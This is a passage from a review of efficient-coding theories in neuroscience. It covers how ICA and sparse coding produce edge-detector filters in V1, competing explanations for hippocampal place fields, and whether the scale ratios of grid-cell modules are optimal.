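Bell and Sejnowski arrived at similar filters by requiring independence instead of sparseness. Their method, independent component analysis, assumes that each image patch x is a mixture of independent causes s, with x = As, and looks for filters W whose responses u = Wx recover those causes. Independence is stricter than whiteness. The mixed code in the earlier example is white, but its units are not independent.

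Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, passed each response through an S-shaped curve and adjusted the filters to maximise the joint entropy of the outputs. This extends the reasoning behind Laughlin's fly cell to many cells: the joint entropy is highest when each output uses all its levels equally and no output predicts another. For the curve y = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the update is

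ΔW ∝ [Id + (1 − 2y)uᵀ] W,

where Id is the identity matrix. The filters stop changing when the average of (2y − 1)uᵀ equals the identity matrix. Each response is then uncorrelated with a curved function of every other response. The curve makes the rule sensitive to structure that pairwise correlations miss.

Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar subjects. Most of the filters were localised and oriented. They measured sparseness by kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution and higher when most responses are near zero and a few are very large. Average kurtosis was 10.0 for the independent components, 4.5 for centre-surround whitening filters and 3.7 for principal components. The most independent filters were also the sparsest, although the S-shaped curve already built in the assumption of sparse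 causes.

Sparse coding can use more patterns than the input has dimensions, while Bell and Sejnowski's method has exactly one filter per dimension. Their filters were also mostly thin and limited to high spatial frequencies, whereas cells in the cortex cover several octaves of spatial frequency. When they used Olshausen's whitened and smoothed photographs, however, they too obtained localised patterns at several scales, so some of the difference in results came from how the researchers had prepared the images.

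Simoncelli and Olshausen describe a 1998 study that applied independent component analysis to film, in blocks of 12 × 12 pixels by 12 frames. The resulting filters responded selectively to the direction of motion, a property of many cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) that the method could not have predicted from still photographs.

### Many learning rules give the same filters

Many learning methods besides sparse coding produce edge detectors, so finding them in the cortex is weak evidence that the cortex uses a sparse code. *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (Saxe, Bhand and colleagues, 2011) showed that several algorithms for learning from unlabelled data can account for receptive fields in the primary cortical areas of more than one sense.

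Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, offer a reason for this agreement. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. In the nonlinear form, the connection strengths w of a neuron with input x change according to

Δw ∝ x f(w·x),

where f is a curved function and w keeps a fixed length. On average this rule increases ⟨F(w·x)⟩, where F is the function whose slope is f. If f were a straight line, F would be a square, and for whitened input its average would be the same in every direction. The rule would then have no reason to select one filter over another. When f is curved, the average also depends on the shape of the distribution in each direction. Learning can then pick out directions in which responses are mostly near zero and occasionally large, such as those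 that correspond to edges.

Brito and Gerstner showed that sparse coding, independent component analysis and several models of how synapses change are all forms of this rule. With natural images, the filters' shapes depended strongly on the images and how they were prepared, but only modestly on the choice of nonlinearity. Localised receptive fields developed even when activity across the network was not sparse.

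A cortex could therefore develop edge detectors simply because its synapses follow a common type of learning rule. Evolution may have favoured that rule because sparse codes are useful or for other reasons, and we cannot tell which from the shapes of the filters.

Predicting how cells change in animals raised with abnormal visual input is a harder test of a model than matching normal cells, because the model has to get both the normal filters and their response to an intervention right. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, applied three sparse coding models to such input and found that they could predict the changes in V1. However, Saxe and colleagues report that their algorithms also account for the effects of altered environments, so these successful predictions are better evidence that receptive fields reflect input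 statistics than that the cortex maximises sparseness.

Dorrell and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the mathematical conditions under which sparse coding generates Gabor filters are still unknown. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges, and physiologists often use it to describe simple cells. Olshausen and Field obtained such filters in simulations, but without a proof it is hard to say which features of natural images are essential to the result, or how different the images would have to be to change the prediction.

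Dorrell and colleagues made progress on the problem of rotation. Firing rates cannot be negative, and rotating a set of non-negative responses often makes some of them negative. For a family of simpler models, they proved that if the tuning curves in an optimal code differ enough from one another, every optimal code contains the same curves. This result partly justifies studying cells one at a time. The proof does not cover Olshausen and Field's original algorithm, whose coefficients can be positive or negative.

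### How much redundancy edge detectors remove

If edge detectors exist to reduce redundancy, they should reduce it by much more than other filters do. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) tested this on about 40,000 patches of 7 × 7 pixels from photographs taken in and around Bristol. It compared independent components with principal components, centre-surround whitening filters and a randomly rotated set of whitening filters. All of these remove pairwise correlations, so any difference in how much redundancy they remove comes from the choice of rotation.

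The measure of redundancy extends mutual information from two responses to many. The table shows the reduction in redundancy in bits per response. The first row shows the reduction from random whitening compared with raw pixels, and the other rows show the further reduction beyond random whitening.

| Filters | Colour images | Grey images |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening | 4.07 | 3.13 |
| Centre-surround whitening | 0.06 more | 0.03 more |
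| Principal components | 0.06 more | 0.04 more |
| Independent components (edge detectors) | 0.13 more | 0.08 more |

The edge detectors removed the most redundancy, as expected of filters chosen to minimise it, but random whitening removed nearly as much. Choosing edge-shaped filters accounted for only 3.2 per cent of the total reduction in colour images and 2.4 per cent in grey ones. The gain was about as small with larger patches.

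Eichhorn and colleagues also tried a model in which the shape of the filters makes no difference. In this model, the vector of whitened responses to a patch is equally likely to point in any direction, and only the distribution of its length is fitted. The model has two parameters, whereas independent component analysis had more than 10,000 for the colour patches, yet it fitted new patches better. For colour images, it improved on random whitening by 0.28 bits per response, compared with 0.16 for independent component analysis. For grey images, the improvements were 0.29 and 0.09 bits.

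Independent components probably fit worse because contrast varies from patch to patch. Many filters respond strongly at once in a high-contrast patch, while nearly all respond weakly in a patch of clear sky. The size of one filter's response therefore helps to predict the size of another's, even when the two responses are uncorrelated, and no rotation can remove this dependence. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe how dividing each response by the pooled activity of neighbouring cells can remove it. This kind of contrast gain control also explains several nonlinear properties of cortical cells. Sinz and Bethge (2008) found that it can contribute significantly to removing redundancy from natural images. Eichhorn and colleagues report preliminary results in which gain control and orientation tuning together gave an improvement of about 10 per cent, and gain control alone did only 2 per cent worse.

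Earlier studies had found larger benefits from independent components. One reported an advantage of more than 100 per cent for colour images, but Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same photographs. Another reported an advantage of 15 to 20 per cent after filtering that had already removed many pairwise correlations from the images, which would make the remaining gain look larger by comparison.

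Eichhorn and colleagues acknowledge that a few bits could still matter a lot to perception. To check, they generated artificial patches from the fitted models, but those from the independent component model looked no more natural than those from random whitening. The edge detectors were also worse than principal components at reconstructing pixels, needing up to 1 bit more per response for the same error.

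These results apply to linear models with one filter per input dimension. Eichhorn and colleagues expected that Olshausen and Field's more flexible model might fit images as well as the two-parameter model does. They rejected only the idea that oriented linear filters capture much of the complex structure in images, and left open whether that structure shaped the cortex. Redundancy is also different from sparseness. Bell and Sejnowski's edge detectors had almost three times the kurtosis of principal components, so edge detectors might use fewer spikes even if they remove little redundancy. The measurements therefore weaken Barlow's explanation of orientation tuning more than they weaken one based on energy.

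### Choosing the input and the response

Calculations like these also depend on how researchers define the input and the response. Simoncelli (2003) discussed seven criticisms of efficient coding in *Vision and the statistics of the visual environment* and considered this one the most fundamental. The theory requires the probability distribution of natural images, which researchers usually replace with a collection of photographs. They must also choose which neurons to consider and whether to measure average firing rates or the timing of individual spikes. The theory leaves these choices open, so it relies on more assumptions than it may seem to. Simoncelli's only reply was that some successful experiments gave reason for optimism.

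When Bell and Sejnowski prepared their photographs differently, the edge detectors they obtained changed scale. Responses in both of the original models can also be negative, whereas a simple cell's firing rate cannot. If modellers see the recordings before deciding how to prepare the photographs or whether to allow negative responses, the prediction is weaker. The same is true of the limit on a single cell's responses.

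Simoncelli partly agreed with critics who say the purpose of vision is not to reconstruct images, and noted that decision theory can include the animal's task as well as the statistics of its environment. He also accepted that estimating information takes enormous amounts of data and that the usual estimates are biased. He agreed that models without noise are too simple, but thought this was often not a fatal flaw because they still make interesting predictions. He was less sympathetic to the complaint that the brain is not concerned with bits, since a bit is just a unit of measurement.

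Some critics argue that the cortex must increase redundancy because it has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres. Simoncelli replied that more neurons need not mean more redundancy if each one carries less information, and that cortical neurons tend to fire less than retinal ones. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that a shortage of cells cannot explain the edge detectors in V1.

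Another objection is that recordings often show correlated activity between neurons. Simoncelli noted that most of these recordings used artificial stimuli, and that the hypothesis requires only that the system move towards independence, which biological limits may prevent it from reaching. He suggested that, more realistically, each stage of a sensory pathway should reduce dependence, and cited a study of the auditory system that found such a reduction. Testing this prediction requires recordings from successive stages. Without them, or a separate estimate of the biological limits, almost any amount of correlation would be compatible with the hypothesis.

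The V1 recordings that Simoncelli reviewed gave mixed support for efficient coding. In one study, showing natural stimuli in the area around a cell's receptive field raised several measures of efficiency. In another, V1 responses were nearly independent of one another even when the stimulus was close to white noise, which seems inconsistent with a code adapted to natural scenes.

### Beyond edges

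Olshausen and Field ended their better-known paper by asking whether the remaining structure in natural images could explain cells in later visual areas, which respond to more complex features. Passi, Robinson and Bonner tested a version of this idea in an 11-layer artificial network in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (May 2026).

Each layer first applies nine fixed filters to its input, eight oriented and one that blurs. It then mixes the results at each location into fewer channels. The network learns only the mixing weights, which are the principal components of the layer's activity, calculated from photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. It learns one layer at a time and uses neither the labels nor error signals from later layers.

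Edge detectors are built into every layer of the network, so it does not have to learn them. Principal component analysis fails on raw pixels but can be useful here because it finds combinations of edge responses, which already contain information about phase.

Passi and colleagues also use a different objective from whitening. They keep the features that vary most and discard the rest, whereas whitening equalises power. They draw on a theory that later visual areas must estimate complex features from limited samples and should therefore devote more resources to the most variable ones. Researchers call both approaches efficient coding, although the two treat highly variable features in opposite ways.

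Early layers in the trained network responded to edges and colours, and later ones to textures, shapes and objects. To test whether people could recognise the features in the last layer, Passi and colleagues showed them a group of 24 images that all strongly activated, or all strongly suppressed, one channel. Participants then chose which of two other groups matched it. They were right 87 per cent of the time for a network trained on 10,000 images, 68 per cent for an untrained network and 96 per cent for one trained with a million labelled images. Accuracy was 60 per cent when only the last layer was trained, so the 87 per cent result depended on training the earlier layers too.

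Passi and colleagues then used each layer's activity to predict human brain responses in the higher part of the ventral stream, the series of visual areas involved in recognising objects. The responses came from eight people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs during functional MRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers fitted the predictions on about 9,000 images per person and tested them on about 1,000 others.

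After unsupervised efficient coding on only 1,000 images, the network predicted brain responses much better than an untrained one. Further training with labels improved the predictions from the sixth layer onwards. This hybrid network also did substantially better than one trained only with labels on the same 1,000 images, but the two were about equal with 10,000 images.

Hybrid networks also learned object categories from fewer examples than conventional ones, even counting the images used for unsupervised learning. Passi and colleagues found that freezing the first five layers after unsupervised learning reduced accuracy only slightly, while freezing five random layers reduced it a lot. When they shuffled the learned weights before training with labels, the advantage disappeared, which suggests that it came from the learned features rather than the general size or spread of the weights.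 The hybrid networks' advantage shrank as the number of categories grew.

Unsupervised learning alone was not enough for strong classification or brain prediction, and the later layers in particular needed labels. The results support efficient coding more as a good starting point for the visual hierarchy than as a complete explanation. Using ImageNet photographs may also have helped, because people select them to show particular objects. The features that vary most in these photographs may therefore be more closely related to object categories than the features that vary most in what an animal sees.

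Passi and colleagues propose an experiment that would not depend on ImageNet. Researchers could have people passively view images with unfamiliar statistics, then measure how well they distinguish features that varied by different amounts in those images. If the visual system adapts to the most variable features of its input, people's perception should shift to favour those features, possibly within minutes or hours.

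## What explains where place cells fire?

An edge detector responds to a pattern on the retina, but no sense organ detects an animal's location, so the brain has to compute it from other signals. Researchers disagree about why place cells are tuned to location. Some models derive place fields as an efficient code for position. Others obtain similar fields from networks that only store memories or predict sensations.

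### Fields in small and large spaces

If every place cell had only the one or two fields seen in small laboratory enclosures, the hippocampus could not cover the space that a wild animal uses. Egyptian fruit bats, for example, fly up to 30 km a night. Eliav, Maimon and colleagues (2021), in *Multiscale representation of very large environments in the hippocampus of flying bats*, estimated that filling the bats' airspace with laboratory-sized fields, one per cell, would require about 10¹³ neurons, roughly 100 million times as many as the upper (dorsal) part of the hippocampal region CA1 contains.

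Eliav and colleagues therefore recorded from bats flying in a tunnel 200 metres long. Of 235 cells in five bats, 196 were place cells, with an average of 4.9 fields in each flight direction. The fields were between 0.6 and 32 metres long. A cell's largest field was on average 4.4 times as long as its smallest, and in some cells it was 20 times as long. In other bats flying in a 6-metre segment of the same tunnel, place cells had only one or two fields.

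Bats don't seem to need long experience of large spaces to develop multiple fields of varied size. They had such fields on their first day in a 130-metre section of the tunnel, and so did laboratory-born bats that had grown up in a 5-metre room and then trained in the full tunnel. *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus* (Park, Dvorak and Fenton, 2011) reports that rats also had multiple fields while exploring a box of only 1.8 by 1.4 metres.

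Place cells also change how they fire when the animal moves to a different environment, which physiologists call remapping. In global remapping, a cell's field in one room does not predict where, or whether, it fires in another. In rate remapping, the field stays in place but the firing rate changes. When the animal returns to a familiar room, the old fields usually reappear.

### Why localised fields can be optimal

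In 2018 Anirvan Sengupta and colleagues derived place fields from a principle called similarity matching, which requires similar inputs to evoke similar patterns of activity. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, write the quantity to be maximised as

∬ (x·x′ − α) g(x)·g(x′) dp(x) dp(x′), with g(x) ≥ 0.

Here x and x′ are the inputs at two positions, and their product x·x′ measures how similar they are. g(x) lists the firing rates of all the cells at a position, so g(x)·g(x′) is the overlap between two patterns of activity. The terms dp weight each position by how often the animal visits it, and a further constraint fixes the total activity at each position. Overlap raises the score when the two inputs are more similar than the threshold α and lowers it when they are less similar.

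Firing rates cannot be negative, so the overlap cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when no cell fires at both positions. The best code therefore tends to make each cell fire only at positions with similar inputs.

Six positions spaced evenly around a ring are enough to show this. The similarity of two positions is the cosine of the angle between them, α is 0.2, and the squared responses at each position add up to 1. The score is the sum over all ordered pairs of positions, including each position paired with itself.

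| Code | Score |
|---|---|
| Two cells with cosine and sine tuning, negative responses allowed | 18 |
| Each cell fires at two neighbouring positions | 6.6 |
| Each cell fires at one position | 4.8 |
| Each cell fires at two opposite positions | −2.4 |

If responses can be negative, two broadly tuned cells give the highest possible score. When responses can't be negative, localised fields do much better than fields on opposite sides of the ring. Some overlap between neighbours also helps, and how much it helps depends on α.

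*Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) explains that the optimal fields on a continuous ring with an unlimited number of cells are truncated cosines. Each field peaks at one angle, falls to zero on both sides and is zero elsewhere, and together the fields tile the ring. Similar results hold on a sphere. Dorrell and Whittington add that a recent study using an information-theoretic measure of coding quality also favoured place cells.

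The theorem does not depend on navigation. *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019) applied the same objective to 71 photographs of a shoe, each rotated 5° further than the last. The network's 100 units became tuned to particular angles of the shoe. In *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019), the inputs lay along two spiral arcs, and fields overlapped only with others on the same arc. Similarity matching can therefore explain why tuning to a continuous variable is localised, but not why that variable is position, because the modeller determines the variable by choosing the inputs.

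It also has trouble explaining the bats' multiple fields. The objective penalises any cell that fires at two dissimilar places, so it discourages extra fields even when there are too few cells to tile a large space. Dorrell and Whittington report that place cells remain the preferred code even with few neurons.

Multiple fields are more efficient by other measures. Eliav and colleagues simulated six codes, none of them a grid code, and estimated the bat's position from the activity of each. In a 1,000-metre environment, about 50 neurons with multiple fields of varied size were enough to estimate its position to within 2 metres on average, whereas codes with a single field per cell required far more neurons. Varying the field size within each cell, as well as between cells, made the largest errors about ten times smaller. A cell fires more spikes as the bat crosses a large field than a small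 one, so the spike count helps show which field the bat is in. In small environments all six codes were about equally accurate, but the single-field codes used less energy, which could explain why cells have so few fields there.

A shortage of cells does produce multiple fields in a sparse coding model. *Learning an Efficient Hippocampal Place Map from Entorhinal Inputs* (Lian and Burkitt, 2021) adapted Olshausen and Field's method so that responses and connections could not be negative. The model's 100 hippocampal cells were trained to reconstruct the activity of entorhinal cells in a simulated box one metre square. When the inputs were varied grid cells, the hippocampal cells developed single fields that tiled the box. With fewer hippocampal cells or less varied grids, more of the hippocampal cells had several fields. Single fields also developed when weakly tuned cells replaced the grid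 cells, so grid input isn't necessary to produce them.

### Place fields from memory and prediction

Benna and Fusi (2021), in *Place cells may simply be memory cells*, argue that place tuning results from compressing memories. Suppose 20 experiences each differ from a common pattern in 5 per cent of neurons. If half the neurons are active, storing every experience in full takes 1 bit per neuron per experience. Storing the common pattern once, plus each experience's differences from it, takes about 0.34 bits per neuron per experience.

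Their network is a sparse autoencoder, which learns such a code by reconstructing its input from a layer with few active units. A simulated animal walks in straight lines between the walls of a square room. The input combines its direction, its distance from the last wall and its starting point along that wall. Units in the compressed layer developed place fields, and the network could recall many more experiences than one with fixed random connections. However, the three inputs together determine the animal's exact position, so any code from which they can be reconstructed must also contain position. The more distinctive prediction is that place fields should keep shifting with recent experience, because the network continues to learn.

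Another group of models relies on the fact that an animal's surroundings change slowly as it moves, even if individual sensory signals fluctuate quickly. In 2007 Mathias Franzius and colleagues trained a network on the views of a simulated rat to find features that varied as slowly as possible without being constant. These features were spread across the whole room, and a further sparse coding step turned them into place fields. The rat's movements determined what the cells encoded. If it turned its head quickly relative to its change in position, the slow features reflected position, but other patterns of movement produced cells tuned to head direction.

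Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues (2025), in *Time Makes Space*, modelled CA3, a hippocampal region whose cells are heavily connected to one another, as a recurrent autoencoder. Each sensory channel varied smoothly and randomly across a simulated room. The network received noisy inputs with some channels missing and had to reconstruct all the channels while keeping its firing rates low. In a typical run, about 10 per cent of the hidden units were active. Around 80 per cent of those scored above 5 on a measure of spatial information, compared with an average of 0.29 for the inputs.

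Wang and colleagues explain these fields geometrically. As the animal walks, its sensory input traces a smooth curve through the space of possible inputs. A unit fires when the input is on one side of a boundary, so a curve that crosses the boundary and then bends back across it produces a single bump of activity. Such a unit is more useful for reconstruction than one that fires equally everywhere or keeps firing more along the whole route.

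The network also remapped. After it had learned 20 rooms, the average correlation between its activity maps was 0.71 for repeat visits to the same room and 0.16 for different rooms. In recordings from rats, the values were 0.65 and 0.08. Different rooms had unrelated sensory maps, so the low correlation between their activity maps is partly built in. The return of the old fields on repeat visits is better evidence for the model, because the network had to keep them while it learned other rooms.

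In *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025) trained a network with the explicit objective of tracking its position while limiting its activity. The network receives only its velocity and a signal identifying the environment. A fixed rule converts the output units' activity into a position by averaging the centres of the active units. A unit's centre is the average of the places where it fires, weighted by its firing rate.

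The output units developed place fields, while units in the layer before them became tuned to the room's boundaries, although boundaries were not an input. Both layers remapped between environments. But the decoding rule favours single fields from the start. If a unit has equal fields at 20 cm and 80 cm along a track, its centre is at 50 cm, where it may not fire at all. The model therefore shows how a network can produce localised fields when its decoding rule favours them, but it is less suited to explaining cells with many fields.

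*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts its next sensory observation from incomplete current observations, its speed and its turns. It has 2,048 units, each either excitatory or inhibitory, and half of them receive no outside input. One trained network contained 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones. Ten runs from different starting points produced an average of 299 place-like units, with a standard deviation of 5. Place-like units also appeared in nearly all of 1,000 combinations of noise, missing input and rate of decay. They developed before the grid-like units, just as place cells develop before grid cells in young rodents.

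### A random layout as the null model

The layout of place fields could also be largely random. Rich, Liaw and Lee (2014), in *Large environments reveal the statistical structure governing hippocampal representations*, recorded from rats on a new 48-metre track. The activity fit well with a two-parameter model in which each cell has its own propensity to form fields and the fields fall at random along the track.

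*Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities* (Mainali, Azeredo da Silveira and Burak, 2025) proposed a model that also generates the fields' sizes and shapes. Each cell receives an input that varies smoothly and randomly with location, and it fires wherever this input exceeds a threshold. High, wide peaks in the input give larger fields than peaks that barely reach the threshold, so a single cell has fields of different sizes. The input is a Gaussian process, meaning its values at any set of locations have a joint Gaussian distribution. A cell that adds up many weak inputs through random synapses would receive approximately this kind of total input.

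For a track, standard results on random functions give the expected number of fields. If the input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its correlation over a distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), the number of fields per metre is

exp(−θ²/2) / (2πℓ),

where θ is the threshold and ℓ sets the smoothness. With illustrative values of θ = 1.2 and ℓ = 3.2 metres, a 200-metre tunnel would contain about five fields per cell, each a little under 5 metres long on average. When the threshold is high, widely separated fields are almost independent, so the gaps between them should have a roughly exponential distribution. Eliav and colleagues found such a distribution in their bats.

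Mainali and colleagues found that the model accounts for the arrangement of fields. They also confirmed further predictions about field shape with data from bats and rodents, according to a talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide. *Hidden order in the brain's GPS*, a statement from Azeredo da Silveira's institute, IOB, suggests that mostly random synaptic connections could produce the irregular fields.

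This makes the random model a useful null hypothesis for claims that the layout is optimised. Eliav and colleagues showed that varied fields encode a large space better than uniform ones, but thresholding a random input produces varied fields whether or not they are useful. To show that the layout is optimised, researchers would have to show that recorded fields locate the animal more accurately than random fields with the same threshold and smoothness. Localised fields in a trained network need a similar control, because in the sensory model of Wang and colleagues, a unit that adds up the room's smooth random maps and has a high threshold would have localised fields even before training.

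A random layout of place fields can still be efficient. Shannon used randomly chosen codes to prove how much information a noisy channel can carry. Burak, quoted in Hebrew University's *The Brain's Map of Space*, believes that the brain tunes the statistics of its random code to represent large environments efficiently. On that view, evolution or learning would adjust the threshold and the smoothness but leave the location of each field to chance. Researchers could test this by checking whether the measured threshold and smoothness are close to the values that give the most accurate code for the available energy.

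The random model may also explain part of the difference between small and large spaces. With an average of 4.9 fields in 200 metres, or one every 41 metres, a 6-metre stretch would usually contain one field or none. But Eliav and colleagues argue that the map of the short segment is not just a small part of the map of the full tunnel. If it were, many cells should have fired along the segment's entire length, because their fields would be longer than the segment. Instead, 83 per cent of the active cells had distinct place fields, the same proportion as in the full tunnel, and these fields were much smaller. For the random model to fit these results, the input would have to vary over shorter distances in small spaces, and the model does not explain why it would.

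### Observations that separate the accounts

All of these accounts can produce localised fields in a small room, so such fields don't help us choose between them. Remapping helps only slightly, because the networks of Wang and colleagues and of Pettersen and colleagues both remap, and the random model would too if it received a new random input in each environment.

A better test is to change what the animal senses while keeping the room's geometry and the animal's route the same. Wang and colleagues predict that place fields will break down if sensory input changes rapidly. Benna and Fusi's theory implies that place fields should depend on how compressible the input is. In a talk, Fusi described a virtual reality experiment that varied this compressibility while recording thousands of hippocampal neurons in mice, and said the place cells changed as the theory predicts. Pettersen's network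 receives no sensory detail beyond the signal that identifies the environment, so it doesn't explain this change.

Blocking the recurrent connections in CA3 would test the explanation of remapping. If the sensory model of Wang and colleagues is right, place fields should remain intact, but the old fields should not return when the animal re-enters a familiar room. Eliav and colleagues suggest that multiple fields in CA1 come from CA3 cells with one field each. That may not hold for rats, since Park and colleagues found that CA3 cells also had several fields in their larger box.

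Some place field layouts depart from the simplest random model, in which every location is equivalent. In *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population*, Tanni, de Cothi and Barry (2022) found that rats in large enclosures had small, numerous fields near the walls and larger, more widely spaced ones in the interior. The overall distribution of activity was the same everywhere, but the set of active cells changed faster where the rat's view changed faster. In *Leveraging place field repetition to understand positional versus nonpositional inputs* (2025), some cells recorded in a maze had fields in several places of the same type, such as horizontal alleys.

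Both findings suggest that place fields depend on what an animal senses at a location as well as on its coordinates. Similarity matching could accommodate them if x described the animal's view instead of its coordinates, and the random model could do so if its input varied smoothly with the view. But in the bats' tunnel, fields did not cluster near landmarks, and small and large fields occurred throughout. Eliav and colleagues thought the landmarks were probably not very noticeable to the bats. Repeating the experiment with more conspicuous landmarks would show whether the layout of the fields is independent of what the bats see.

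## Are grid cells an efficient code for position?

Place fields fall so irregularly that chance may explain much of their layout. Grid cells' fields are too regular for that, and many theorists have explained the regularity as an efficient way to encode position. Their calculations show that an animal's position can be read much more precisely from grid cells than from the same number of single-field place cells. However, Dorrell and Whittington argue in their review of these theories that irregular codes would be even more efficient. In their view, the regular pattern makes sense only if the brain also uses grid cells for path integration, which is tracking position by adding up one's own movements.

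The review lists four facts that a theory should explain:

- A grid cell's fields form a hexagonal lattice.
- Each grid cell belongs to a module, a group of cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. Together, the cells in a module cover every possible shift.
- An animal has several modules, each with its own lattice.
- Some cells, called conjunctive cells, fire at the points of a lattice only when the animal is also facing in a particular direction.

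Physiologists had to record many grid cells in one animal before they could be sure about modules. In *The entorhinal grid map is discretized* (2012), Stensola and colleagues recorded up to 186 in a single rat. The cells formed a few modules with distinct spacings and orientations, and the modules could respond independently when the environment changed shape.

### How several scales save cells

Suppose an animal on an 8-metre track needs to know its position to the nearest metre. A place code, with one cell for each metre, needs eight cells. *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* (Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian, 2015) describes a grid code that needs only six. Two cells with fields 4 metres wide indicate which half of the track the animal is in. Two cells with repeating 2-metre fields then indicate which half of that half, and two with repeating 1-metre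 fields indicate which of the remaining two metres. The saving grows with the length of the track. On a 1,024-metre track, the place code would need 1,024 cells and the grid code 20.

That example assumes perfectly reliable cells, whereas real grid cells often fire only one or two spikes as an animal crosses a field. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012), in *Optimal Population Codes for Space*, therefore compared the two codes using noisy model neurons. They simulated 100 cells on a straight track, with each cell firing an average of three spikes per reading at the peak of its tuning curve, and worked out the most likely position from the spike counts. Ten modules of ten cells, with spacings that shrank by a fixed ratio from one module to the next, gave much smaller errors than the best arrangement of 100 place cells. The spacings did not have to follow this pattern exactly, since about three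 quarters of 885 grid codes with random spacings also beat the best place code.

The grid codes that did badly tended to have modules with similar spacings. In principle, such modules can cover long distances, because two modules that repeat every 12 and 17 units return to the same combination only after 204 units. But if noise shifts the reading of the 12-unit module by one unit, the estimated position can jump by 85 units. When spacings differ widely, the coarse modules narrow the position to a small part of the track, and the finer ones locate the animal within it.

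Theorists have also calculated how precision improves with the number of cells. According to *Neural Coding as a Statistical Testing Problem* (2022), n place cells can detect distances down to the order of 1/n, while n grid cells can reach 2⁻ⁿ. With 20 cells, that is about a twentieth of the track for place cells and a millionth for grid cells. Mathis and his co-authors had already shown in *Resolution of Nested Neuronal Representations Can Be Exponential* (2012) that precision could improve exponentially.

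### The best ratio between scales

Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian asked how much the modules should differ in scale for the brain to reach a given precision with as few cells as possible. Let λᵢ be the lattice spacing of module i, counting from coarse to fine, and lᵢ the width of its fields. In the simplest version of the model, a decoder uses only the most active cell in each module, so each module narrows the animal's position to a disc of width lᵢ.

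The fields of a module's cells must together cover one repeating unit of the lattice. The unit's area is proportional to λᵢ² and each field's area to lᵢ², so the module needs a number of cells proportional to (λᵢ/lᵢ)².

No cell in the next module can have two fields within that disc, because the decoder could not determine which of them the animal was in. The next module's spacing λᵢ₊₁ must therefore be at least lᵢ. Wider fields need fewer cells, so the number of cells is smallest when lᵢ is as large as this rule allows, which means lᵢ = λᵢ₊₁. Each module then needs a number of cells proportional to r², where r = λᵢ/λᵢ₊₁ is the ratio between neighbouring scales.

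Each module also divides the area where the animal could be by r². To divide it by R in total, the brain needs m modules, where r²ᵐ = R, so m = ln R / (2 ln r). The total number of cells is proportional to

m r² = (ln R / 2) × (r² / ln r).

A larger ratio needs fewer modules but more cells in each. Setting the derivative of r²/ln r to zero gives 2 ln r = 1, so the best ratio is √e, or about 1.65. The ratio should be the same for every pair of neighbouring modules, because numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal.

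The same reasoning favours a hexagonal lattice. If fields must be at least a certain distance apart, the lattice that needs the fewest cells is the one that packs discs of that width most tightly, which in two dimensions is hexagonal. A square lattice would need about 15 per cent more cells. Mathis, Stemmler and Herz (2015), in *Probable nature of higher-dimensional symmetries underlying mammalian grid-cell activity patterns*, also found that hexagonal lattices give the best resolution on a surface.

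Wei and colleagues then considered a decoder that combines the spikes of all the cells. A fine module alone gives several likely positions, one lattice spacing apart, and the coarser modules must rule out all but one. The coarser modules' combined estimate falls off gradually instead of stopping at a sharp edge, so the wrong positions must be further from the right one. This lowers the best ratio to about 1.44.

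Measured ratios are close to both values. Wei and colleagues read the data off graphs in two earlier papers. Six ratios from five rats in one paper averaged 1.64 (standard deviation 0.09), and 24 ratios from 16 rats in the other, by Stensola and colleagues, averaged 1.42 (standard deviation 0.17). *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (Kang and Balasubramanian, 2019) reports that individual ratios range from 1.2 to 2.0.

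The table shows how much a departure from √e would cost with the simple decoder.

| Ratio r | r² / ln r | Extra cells needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.90 | 45% |
| 1.4 | 5.83 | 7% |
| 1.65 | 5.44 | none |
| 2.0 | 5.77 | 6% |
| 3.0 | 8.19 | 51% |

Because the optimum is so flat, the match is weaker evidence than it seems. A rat with a ratio of 1.4 or 2 would need only 6 or 7 per cent more grid cells than one with the ideal ratio, so natural selection would only weakly favour 1.65. Wei and colleagues treat this tolerance as a strength, since it allows animals to develop slightly different grids without needing many more cells. But it also makes the theory hard to refute. Ratios from 1.43 to 1.96 need at most 5 per cent more cells with the simple decoder, as do ratios from 1.28 to 1.66 with the combined one. Together, these ranges cover most of the ratios ever measured. The two averages also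 match different decoders, and nobody knew beforehand which decoder the brain uses.

The theory predicts that average ratios should not be as low as 1.2 or as high as 3, and measured averages fall between those values. But any other theory that gives ratios between about 1.4 and 2 would pass the same test, and Dorrell and Whittington report that models of how modules develop also fit the measurements. Some of those models predict that the ratio varies between pairs of modules. Recording several modules at once is difficult, so it is still unclear whether real ratios are constant.

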